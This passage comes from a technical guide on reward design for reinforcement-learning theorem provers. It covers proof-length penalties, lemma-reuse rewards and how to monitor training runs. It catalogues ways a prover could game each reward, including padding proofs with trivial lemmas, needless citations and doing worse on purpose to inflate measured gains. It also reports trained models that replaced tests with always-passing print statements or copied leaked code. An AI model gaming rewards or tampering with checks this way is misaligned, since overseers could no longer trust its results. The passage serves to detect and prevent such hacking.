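| Checking time | Write out a long list of explicit facts that Lean can check quickly | The count ignores the amount of text |
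| Length of the model's reasoning | Reason in comments inside the proof | Proof-length counts usually skip comments |

Some of these loopholes are easy to close. A program can count the tactics inside brackets and nested proofs as well as those at the top level. LEVER's count includes the tokens of helper lemmas and definitions. Limiting tactic size also helps. NanoProof allows 24 tokens per tactic, which leaves little room for hidden steps, while REAP allows up to 1,024. Kripner and Straka also split complex human tactics into simple ones before training, so NanoProof starts out writing simple tactics, which makes the tactic count more informative. Counting both tokens and heartbeats, which Gu and colleagues suggest as future work, would make it harder to shorten a proof by making Lean do more computation.

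None of these counts measures whether a proof is easy to understand. Jain and colleagues try to measure this more closely with topical impurity, the number of library results a proof uses from outside the subject of its theorem. In their example, a proof by integration that a triangle has area ½ has 25 such references, while a proof that halves a square has six. On PutnamBench problems, searching with this measure reduced impurity by 42%, compared with 33% for rewriting finished proofs. Jain and colleagues identify a theorem's subject from the names and folders of Lean's library, so their measure is also only a proxy for what a mathematician would prefer.

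## Rewarding lemmas that can be reused

A good lemma can shorten many proofs, whereas a length penalty shortens them one at a time. *LeanSearch v2* (2026), a paper on searching Lean's library, notes that the right library result can reduce a long derivation to a single tactic. A prover could in principle build its own library, so that each theorem it proves makes later ones easier to prove.

This benefit is hard to reward because it comes after the reward is computed. Suppose a prover can finish a theorem with a 10-tactic argument, or prove a general lemma in 16 tactics and apply it in one. The lemma makes this proof seven tactics longer, but if it later replaces the same argument in 20 proofs, it shortens them by 180 tactics in total. A pass-or-fail reward gives both proofs of the original theorem the same score, and a length penalty favours the one without the lemma. GRPO computes the advantages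 as soon as Lean has checked the group of proofs, before the prover has attempted the later theorems.

*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a prover that builds proofs from the bottom up. The paper ranks a lemma by how much it saves in the proofs that contain it, but no existing proof contains a newly generated lemma, so lemmas have to come from finished proofs. Supplying new runs with lemmas from proofs of easy problems led to proofs of 143 theorems beyond a base set of 554.

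### Three measures of reuse

A designer can count the later proofs that use a lemma, add up how much it shortens them, or measure how much more often the prover succeeds when the lemma is available.

Counting how often a lemma is used is the easiest way to measure reuse, but a low count does not make a lemma bad. In the Lean libraries that *Lean Census* (2026) compares, between 29% and 53% of theorems are used only once.

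Length saved, or compression, also takes the cost of storing the lemma into account. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simple code in which a reference takes one symbol. If a fragment with b symbols occurs r times, naming it saves

```
saving = (r − 1)(b − 1) − 2
```

The table gives the result for a fragment with 12 symbols.

| Occurrences | Symbols without the definition | Symbols with it | Saving |
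|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 2 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 120 | 23 | 97 |

According to the paper, a positive saving does not guarantee that future inference will be faster. A lemma can shorten the proofs already in a library without helping to find new ones.

Some compression measures also miss the most useful kind of lemma, a general one that can be applied to different values. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) expands all the lemmas in a proof and looks for repeated parts. By this measure, Mathlib achieves 73% of the compression available in its proofs. But the measure does not count a general lemma whose uses involve different values, because each use expands into different parts.

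The rise in success rate is closest to what the designer wants:

```
gain(L) = average over later theorems of [ p(with L) − p(without L) ]
```

where p is the prover's success rate on a theorem. It is also the most expensive to measure.

### LEGO-Prover

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system designed to grow a library of lemmas in Isabelle. It uses ChatGPT without further training and has two parts that run side by side.

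The prover breaks an informal proof into steps and requests lemmas that might help. It then retrieves a few related lemmas from the library and writes the Isabelle proof with these in its prompt. The evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones, for example by making them more general. Isabelle checks every new lemma, and a text comparison rejects any that are too similar to a stored one.

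The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. With 50 attempts per problem, the system solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. The version without the library also had no evolver, so it used less computation.

The developers examined 135 solved problems and found that about a quarter of the solutions drew on retrieved lemmas. Half of these copied a lemma directly, and the rest imitated one. However, this count does not show whether any lemma was used in more than one problem, and a lemma that the system writes for one problem and uses only there does not make later theorems easier to prove.

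### Checking whether the lemmas were reused

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the published logs of LEGO-Prover's successful attempts for lemmas that appeared in more than one solution. They looked for exact copies and, as a looser test, for the lemma's name.

| Problems and source of informal proofs | Problems solved | Lemmas in prompts | Lemmas reused verbatim | Lemma names reused |
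|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, model | 127 | 374 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation, human | 135 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, model | 111 | 255 | 0 | 2 |
| Test, human | 122 | 339 | 1 | 2 |

Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, were included in the prompt of a successful attempt. Just one appeared verbatim in two solutions, and none appeared in three, even by name.

A lemma could still help as an example to imitate. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass between problems. On 12 validation problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original LEGO-Prover. They suggest that LEGO-Prover gains mainly from retrying failed lemmas. They also acknowledge that such a small set puts a shared library at a disadvantage, and that the benchmark may offer few opportunities for reuse.

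The same researchers reran the system with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) and found that it could use lemmas but did not reuse them. They measured indirect use by the share of a lemma's tokens that would have to change for it to appear in a solution. Retrieved lemmas resembled at least one solution more closely than other library lemmas did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers required a resemblance to two solutions. In the largest experiment, 13 of 189 solutions copied a retrieved lemma, but no lemma appeared verbatim in two solutions.

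They also compared costs with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that turns an informal proof into Isabelle without a library. A LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems solved.

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
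|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's lead with the stronger models disappears or nearly disappears when costs are equal. The smallest subsets contain only about 24 problems, and the original ChatGPT models are no longer current, so the comparison does not exactly repeat the 2023 experiment. LEGO-Prover's developers do not appear to have published a reply.

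TroVE, a system that stores Python functions for solving mathematics problems, had a similar result. Its developers reported 22% accuracy, against 12% for a baseline without stored functions. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) gave the baseline the same 15 samples per problem as TroVE, and the baseline's accuracy rose to 24%.

### Extracting lemmas from existing proofs

Using finished proofs avoids the delay, because a program can immediately check where a new lemma would have helped. To find such lemmas in Metamath, *REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took human proofs that use a known theorem, replaced the reference with the theorem's full proof, and trained a network to identify the inserted part. The network recovered the exact theorem in 19.6% of test cases.

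The network also proposed theorems that were not in the library. After removing duplicates and 302 proposals that covered an entire existing proof, Zhou and colleagues had 1,923 left. Rewriting the library with these theorems saved about 400,000 steps. The new theorems had an average of 83 uses each, but nearly two-thirds had none, and one accounted for 38% of all uses. A reward based on total uses would therefore depend heavily on a few very common patterns.

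Zhou and colleagues then trained the same prover on the original and the rewritten libraries. It proved 557 of 2,720 test theorems after training on the original library and 632 after training on the rewritten one, and 31% of the successful proofs used a new theorem. This is good evidence that extracted lemmas can help a prover, although some of the gain may come from training on shorter proofs.

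### Lemma pools in recent provers

Many recent provers keep lemmas only while working on one theorem. *Seed-Prover* (2025) writes them as separate declarations before the main theorem, so it can track which ones remain unproved and combine lemmas from different attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* stores each lemma once it compiles and uses it in later steps of the same run. *Aristotle* (2025) generates lemmas for its target theorem and tries to prove them first. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes the lemmas that systems like Seed-Prover generate as ad hoc scaffolding, which these systems often discard. Success for these provers means proving the current theorem, so their results don't show whether the lemmas would help prove others.

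The strongest evidence for a lasting library comes from *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Lean system that alternates between two stages. In the first, it tries to prove training theorems and splits the hard ones into smaller results. In the second, it groups similar results, prompts a language model for a more general lemma that covers each group, and adds the lemmas it can prove to the library. It also removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the least-used lemmas.

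After five cycles on about 100 training problems per area, the system attempted separate test problems with GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used in tests | Total uses | Theorems proved | Theorems whose proofs used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

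Every use here applies a lemma from training to a new theorem, which LEGO-Prover hardly ever did. In number theory and combinatorics, however, most of the lemmas used in tests were used only once.

DreamProver proved 104 of the 154 inequalities with its library and 55 without one. It proved 61 when it built the library in a single pass and retrieved lemmas much as LEGO-Prover does. Curating the library therefore seems to matter more than its size. The comparison is not entirely equal, because the reported token counts per test problem do not appear to include the tokens used to build the library.

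### How a prover could game each measure

The use count is the easiest to raise. The following proof cites a lemma it does not need.

```lean
lemma small_fact : (2 : ℕ) ≤ 3 := by norm_num

theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have _ := small_fact
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

A filter like ProD-RL's would remove this citation, because the proof works without it. The filter would keep a stored lemma `p ∧ q → p` that the prover uses in place of `h.1`, although that lemma contributes nothing either.

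DreamProver's results show how often a prover can use lemmas for theorems it could prove without them, even when it has no incentive to inflate the count of lemmas used. If the version with the library also proved all 55 inequalities that the version without it proved, at least 22 of the 71 theorems whose proofs used a lemma were provable without the library.

Rewarding compression discourages needless citations because they add text. However, a prover could inflate the saving by writing the same long argument in many proofs before replacing it with a lemma. A designer can limit this by comparing against the shortest known proofs, but finding them takes more computation. *Compression is all you need* (2026) describes related problems in choosing definitions, where searching for the best compression takes a lot of computation and a score based on compression needs tuning to avoid trivial solutions.

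A prover can inflate all three measures by storing near-copies of its target theorems. In expert iteration, the prover attempts the same theorems in every round. If it stores a theorem it has just proved, it can prove that theorem in one line next time, which adds to the lemma's use count, shortens the proof and raises the success rate. LEGO-Prover's duplicate filter would not prevent this, because it compares new lemmas with stored lemmas, not with the problems. Measuring reuse on theorems that are new to the prover and not close variants of its training problems would prevent it.

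A prover can also restate Mathlib's results as very general lemmas. For example, it could combine the basic laws of arithmetic into one lemma and cite it in almost every algebraic proof. The lemma's use count would be high, but its compression would be close to zero if the calculation treats Mathlib's results as already available. LEGO-Prover's developers acknowledge that some of its lemmas were trivial or already in Isabelle's library. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) instructs its lemma planner to reuse or generalise an existing lemma instead of adding a near-duplicate, but this instruction won't prevent near-duplicates if training rewards them.

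### Comparing success with and without the lemma

Comparing the prover's success rates on unseen theorems with and without a lemma resists these exploits best. Citing a lemma needlessly does not raise the success rate. Restating a library result does not raise it either, because the prover can use the original with or without the restatement.

Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a whole library in *ProofEvolve*. They gave a fixed model access to 5,546 of its own checked proofs and tested it on 744 theorems from outside the collection those proofs came from. The success rate rose by about four percentage points, or some 30 theorems. Proofs chosen at random from the same library gave no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from having more examples in the prompt.

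Testing lemmas one at a time takes much more compute. Suppose a lemma raises the average success rate from 20% to 22%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the designer needs about 3,300 attempts with the lemma and 3,300 without it. If the gain comes from a tenth of the theorems, where the rate rises from 20% to 40%, testing only on those theorems takes about 40 attempts with the lemma and 40 without it. But the designer must first identify those theorems without using the results of the same test.

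If the library contains two lemmas that do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear worthless. Removing both shows their combined value but not how to divide the credit. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the size of the library, so a designer would probably have to group similar lemmas before testing removals.

Using the measured gain as a reward adds two risks. If every lemma in a GRPO group is useless, the measured gains still differ by chance, and normalisation scales those differences into updates as large as real differences would produce. If the same model writes the lemmas and is tested with and without them, it could raise the measured gain by doing worse without them. Testing a frozen copy of the prover instead removes that incentive, but the copy becomes outdated as the prover improves.

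### Reuse as a training reward

No published prover appears to have been trained with a reward for lemmas that later proofs reuse. LEGO-Prover, DreamProver and ProofEvolve do not train their language models, and REFACTOR's network learns to imitate human choices. ProD-RL rewards lemmas only for their part in the current proof. *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for judging correctly whether a lemma applies, not for writing lemmas that later proofs can use.

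DreamProver comes closest, because it decides which lemmas to keep based on how often they have been used. Its language model is not trained on this count and so cannot learn to inflate it, but a model trained on it could. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest, as future work, training with GRPO and a reward that may be based on compression. They also recommend reporting, for any such system, how often it reuses lemmas and how its accuracy compares with that of a baseline given the same amount of computation.

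## Combining the rewards and watching the training run

A designer may want to use several of these signals at once, but each can change the effect of the others. For example, if a designer adds a subgoal bonus and a weak proof check at the same time, either could cause a jump in reward. The following order makes it easier to tell which signal caused a change.

1. Harden the final check. The training reward itself should include the statement comparison, the axiom listing and the kernel replay.
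2. Adjust the supply of theorems until a useful share of groups contains both successes and failures.
3. Add one auxiliary reward at a time, and run a control from the same checkpoint without it.
4. Prefer potential-based shaping or a gated bonus to a reward for failed attempts.
5. Cap any additive reward at the loss of success that would be acceptable.
6. Fade it out as successes appear.

The fourth step has a drawback. Potential-based shaping has no effect on whole-proof GRPO, and a gated bonus gives no signal when every attempt fails. If the model still proves none of the hardest theorems after the supply of theorems improves, the remaining option is to reward failed attempts, which is why the last two steps are needed.

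*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few GPUs, gives a similar order. It starts with supervised training, adds partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and makes the reward depend on correctness once the model exploits the combined reward.

### Rationing attempts at unproved theorems

The second step involves choosing between practising theorems the prover sometimes proves and trying ones it has never proved. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, set fixed quotas for this while training 27-billion-parameter models on software and office tasks. Unsolved tasks got 20% of the attempts, tasks solved at least once got 60%, and tasks from earlier training stages got 20%. The program gave priority to solved tasks with a recent success rate near 25% and temporarily suspended unsolved tasks after repeated failures.

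They compared quotas with uniform sampling on a set of software tasks, 83% of which had no success in eight initial attempts. With no earlier stage to revisit, they set the quota for unsolved tasks at a quarter of the attempts. After 25 training steps, the model trained with quotas passed 42.9% of the tests on a separate benchmark, compared with 39.8% for uniform sampling. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the advantage is uncertain. But uniform sampling led to solutions for 33 of the initially unsolved tasks, compared with only 15 for the quotas. A designer who mainly wants proofs of new theorems may therefore need a larger quota for unproved ones.

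### Setting the cap and fading the bonus

Given the lower limits derived earlier, a designer can set the cap on a bonus by deciding how much loss of success to accept. If a loss of two percentage points is acceptable, an additive bonus can be at most 0.02 per attempt. On theorems with a 5% success rate, however, two points is two-fifths of all successes, so the cap should suit the hardest theorems that matter. Three additive bonuses of up to 0.02 each could together lower the success rate by six points. For a gated bonus, accepting a 5% relative loss allows a weight of up to about 0.053.

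These limits assume that the weight survives normalisation, so the designer has to apply it after normalising the bonus.

One way to fade the bonus is to reduce its weight separately for each theorem, using the prover's recent success rate p on that theorem:

```
λ(p) = λ₀ · max(0, 1 − p/0.1)
```

The bonus has full weight when the prover's success rate is zero, half weight at 5%, and no weight at 10% or above. This works better than a single schedule for the whole run because some theorems may be added to training late.

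The bonus also needs a fixed end point, since some theorems may never produce a success. *VeriGate* reports that after one pass of ordinary GRPO over a hard set of mathematics problems, the share for which a small model produced no correct sample fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. A bonus that faded only with success would have stayed active on most of those problems.

### Rewards that pull against each other

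Subgoal credit encourages longer proofs and a length penalty encourages shorter ones, but combining them can favour trivial lemmas over useful ones. Suppose each proved lemma adds 0.05 to the reward and each tactic, including the `have` line, subtracts 0.01. A lemma stating that 1 + 1 = 2 takes two tactics, so it raises the reward by 0.03. A useful lemma with an eight-tactic proof takes nine, so it lowers the reward by 0.04.

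The designer can avoid this by giving subgoal credit only in groups without an accepted proof and applying the length penalty only to accepted proofs, so that the two never act in the same group. Using a separate model to shorten finished proofs avoids the conflict altogether.

A second problem is that models tend to learn the easier reward first. *GDPO* tested this on mathematics in ordinary language, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on AIME, a competition with 30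 problems in the version used. Before training, the model scored 55.4%.

| When the length reward applies | Normalising the sum | Normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer within the limit | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Only correct answers within the limit | 53.3% | 57.7% |

Only the version with both changes beat the starting model. A prover can usually earn partial credit more easily than it can complete a proof, so partial credit could dominate in the same way.

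Normalising the sum can also weaken a rare reward, because the reward with more variance dominates. In *Two is better than one*, the higher-variance reward produced gradients 10 to 20 times larger than the other's. At a 1% success rate, a prover's final reward has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A bonus that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.15, so it would have more influence overall.

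Separate normalisation is only a partial solution. As shown earlier, with equal weights it can reinforce a failed proof as strongly as an accepted one. *GDPO* also normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch, and if the batch contains no success, this second step cancels the weight given to the bonus. At a success rate of one in 1,000, about 60% of batches of 512 attempts contain no success. Verma counts separate normalisation among the ideas that failed.

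Removing the division by the standard deviation carries a different risk. When *GDPO* tried this on a tool-use task, the 1.5B model learned to choose tools about as well as it did under ordinary GRPO, but 0% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under GRPO. This may be because the division magnifies small differences in format when answers are otherwise equally good.

### What to log

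Total reward cannot show whether a prover is improving, because it combines the final reward with the bonus and depends on which theorems the program selects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that their sampler keeps favouring harder tasks, so training reward may not rise even when the model improves. Four other measurements are more informative.

- Audited success on a fixed set of held-out theorems, by difficulty, with one attempt and with many.
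- Average auxiliary reward on failed attempts, separately from accepted proofs.
- The share of accepted proofs that fail an independent audit.
- A sample of attempts read by a person, including the failed attempts with the highest auxiliary reward.

The held-out set has to be large enough to show a real change. With one attempt at each of 244 theorems, sampling error can be as much as 3.2 percentage points. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the set grew from 36 samples to 500.

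*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that researchers usually infer reward hacking from separate evaluations because they do not know the true reward for each output. In formal theorem proving, however, a sound Lean check gives the true reward for every proof attempt, so a designer can test in each batch whether attempts with more auxiliary reward succeed more often. This test cannot help with theorems that the prover never proves, because there are no successes to compare.

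The third measurement has to use accepted proofs, not all attempts, as its denominator. In one early *Maco-RL* run, exploits made up 12.33% of all attempts in a set of software tasks but 42.84% of the rewarded ones, so an attempt with an exploit was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The model had learned to recover finished code from places such as build folders and package caches. The share of all attempts understated how much of the behavior reinforced by training was exploitation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed the leaked code and protected the test files.

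In Vamshi and Yang's larger tree search, incomplete proofs accounted for 43% of the apparent solutions but only 3% of the problems attempted. If the training reward already includes an axiom audit, repeating that audit will find nothing new, so the independent audit needs a different method, such as a second kernel.

Monitoring should continue even if no exploit succeeds early in training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming tasks in which they could rewrite the tests. For about ten steps, they often tried this, but their own code did not pass the rewritten tests. They then turned to solving the tasks properly. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this exploit dominated the rest of training.

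Results can also differ between runs with the same settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore reports the share of random seeds that lead to a hacked run, and the model's performance once the loophole is closed. It counts a run as hacked if exploits outnumber correct responses, or if the rate of correct responses falls below half the original model's.

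### Symptoms and tests

A suspicious trend can have a harmless cause, so the table pairs each symptom with a test to confirm the problem. Several tests use a frozen prover, a saved copy that no longer trains. The last column shows whether anyone has reported the problem in a published training run of a formal prover or its statement writer.

| Signal | Symptom of gaming | Test that confirms it | Reported in training? |
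|---|---|---|---|
| Final check | Accepted proofs jump, audited success does not | Compare statements, list axioms and replay the proofs | Yes |
| Generated practice theorems | Convoluted statements or near-copies | Compare progress on the original theorems with and without them | Yes |
| Subgoal credit | More lemmas in failed attempts, no more theorems proved | Give a frozen prover the theorem with and without the lemmas | No |
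| Error-message scores | First errors come later, or more attempts time out | Let a frozen prover continue from just before the error, and compare with a fresh start | No |
| Learned critic | Scores rise while success stays flat | Search for proofs from a sample of highly rated states | No |
| Novelty bonus | Many new states that differ only in unused facts | Remove the unused facts and count the states again | No |
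| Unlikeliness reward | Accepted proofs become longer or oddly worded | Remove comments, names and needless steps, then count distinct proofs | No |
| Length penalty | Failed attempts become very short, or single tactics do more work | Compare success on theorems with long known proofs, and measure heartbeats | Heavier tactics only |
| Reuse reward | Lemma citations rise, success on new theorems does not | Test a frozen prover on unseen theorems with and without the lemmas | No |

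A "no" in the last column may only mean that nobody has trained a prover on the signal or looked for the problem. *VeriGate* does report a symptom much like the critic's in ordinary-language mathematics, where training on a learned critic's combined scores raised those scores while the rate of correct answers stayed flat.

### A worked example

The following run and all its figures are invented. A designer trains a prover with GRPO in groups of eight, using the reward

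```
R = g + 0.05 · min(L, 4)
```

where g is the final reward and L is the number of lemmas proved in the script. The bonus applies to failed attempts too, and training normalises the sum.

| Measurement | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward in training | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Average lemma bonus on failed attempts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average audited success, 8 attempts at each of 500 held-out theorems | 12.1% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
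| Accepted proofs that fail the audit | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Proved lemmas that the script later uses | 62% | 35% | 14% |
| Groups with no accepted proof | 76% | 75% | 75% |

At step 100, nothing looks wrong. By step 200, total reward has risen by half, but held-out success has risen by less than a point, and each success score has a sampling error of about half a point. The fall in used lemmas is the clearer warning. By step 300, total reward is more than double its value at step 100, but held-out success has stalled.

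The audit failures are low and steady, so a faulty check does not explain the pattern. The designer reads the 30 failed attempts with the highest bonus and finds that 22 begin with facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and end in `sorry`. To test whether the lemmas help, the designer gives a frozen prover 400 unproved theorems in three versions. It proves 22 without lemmas, 41 with lemmas from step 100 and 21 with lemmas from step 300, so the early lemmas helped but the later ones do not.

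The reward formula explains the change. Three-quarters of the groups have no accepted proof, so the lemma bonus alone determines their updates. If one failed attempt in such a group has four trivial lemmas and the other seven have three each, its advantage is 2.65, the same as that of a single full proof among seven failures. The cap of 0.2 does not prevent this either, because it is higher than the prover's success rate.

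Lowering the bonus to 0.01 per lemma would leave those advantages unchanged. The designer instead removes it and makes suitable lemmas into practice theorems:

```
R_theorem = 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof of the theorem, otherwise 0
R_lemma   = 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof of the lemma, otherwise 0
```

The program attempts a lemma only if Lean accepts a derivation of the original theorem from the script's lemmas and that derivation fails without the lemma. Each lemma gets its own group of eight attempts. The prover earns nothing for proposing lemmas. A group produces no update if all eight attempts succeed, as they may for a trivial lemma that passes the filter, or if all eight fail, as they may for a lemma that contains the theorem's whole difficulty. If the prover proves every lemma in a script, the program combines the proofs and adds the result to the training data.

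The designer restarts from step 100, before most of the padding appeared. *Maco-RL* shows why the choice of checkpoint and the strength of the repair both matter. On its office tasks, a lenient language-model grader gave full reward to an attempt with 90 rejected tool calls. Two training steps later, every attempt at these tasks contained malformed calls. *Maco-RL* returned to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 for each formatting error, but the problem came back, and it did so again after a second restart with shorter attempts. After a third restart, in which the first malformed call ended the attempt with zero reward, training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps.

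In the invented run, the stall and the padding may have different causes. To find out, the designer trains two branches from step 100, one on the original theorems alone and one that adds the lemma practice. If both rise clearly above 13%, the bonus was probably holding the prover back. If only the second does, the lemma practice is providing a useful signal. If both stall, the bonus caused the padding but not the lack of progress, and the designer next changes the supply of theorems.
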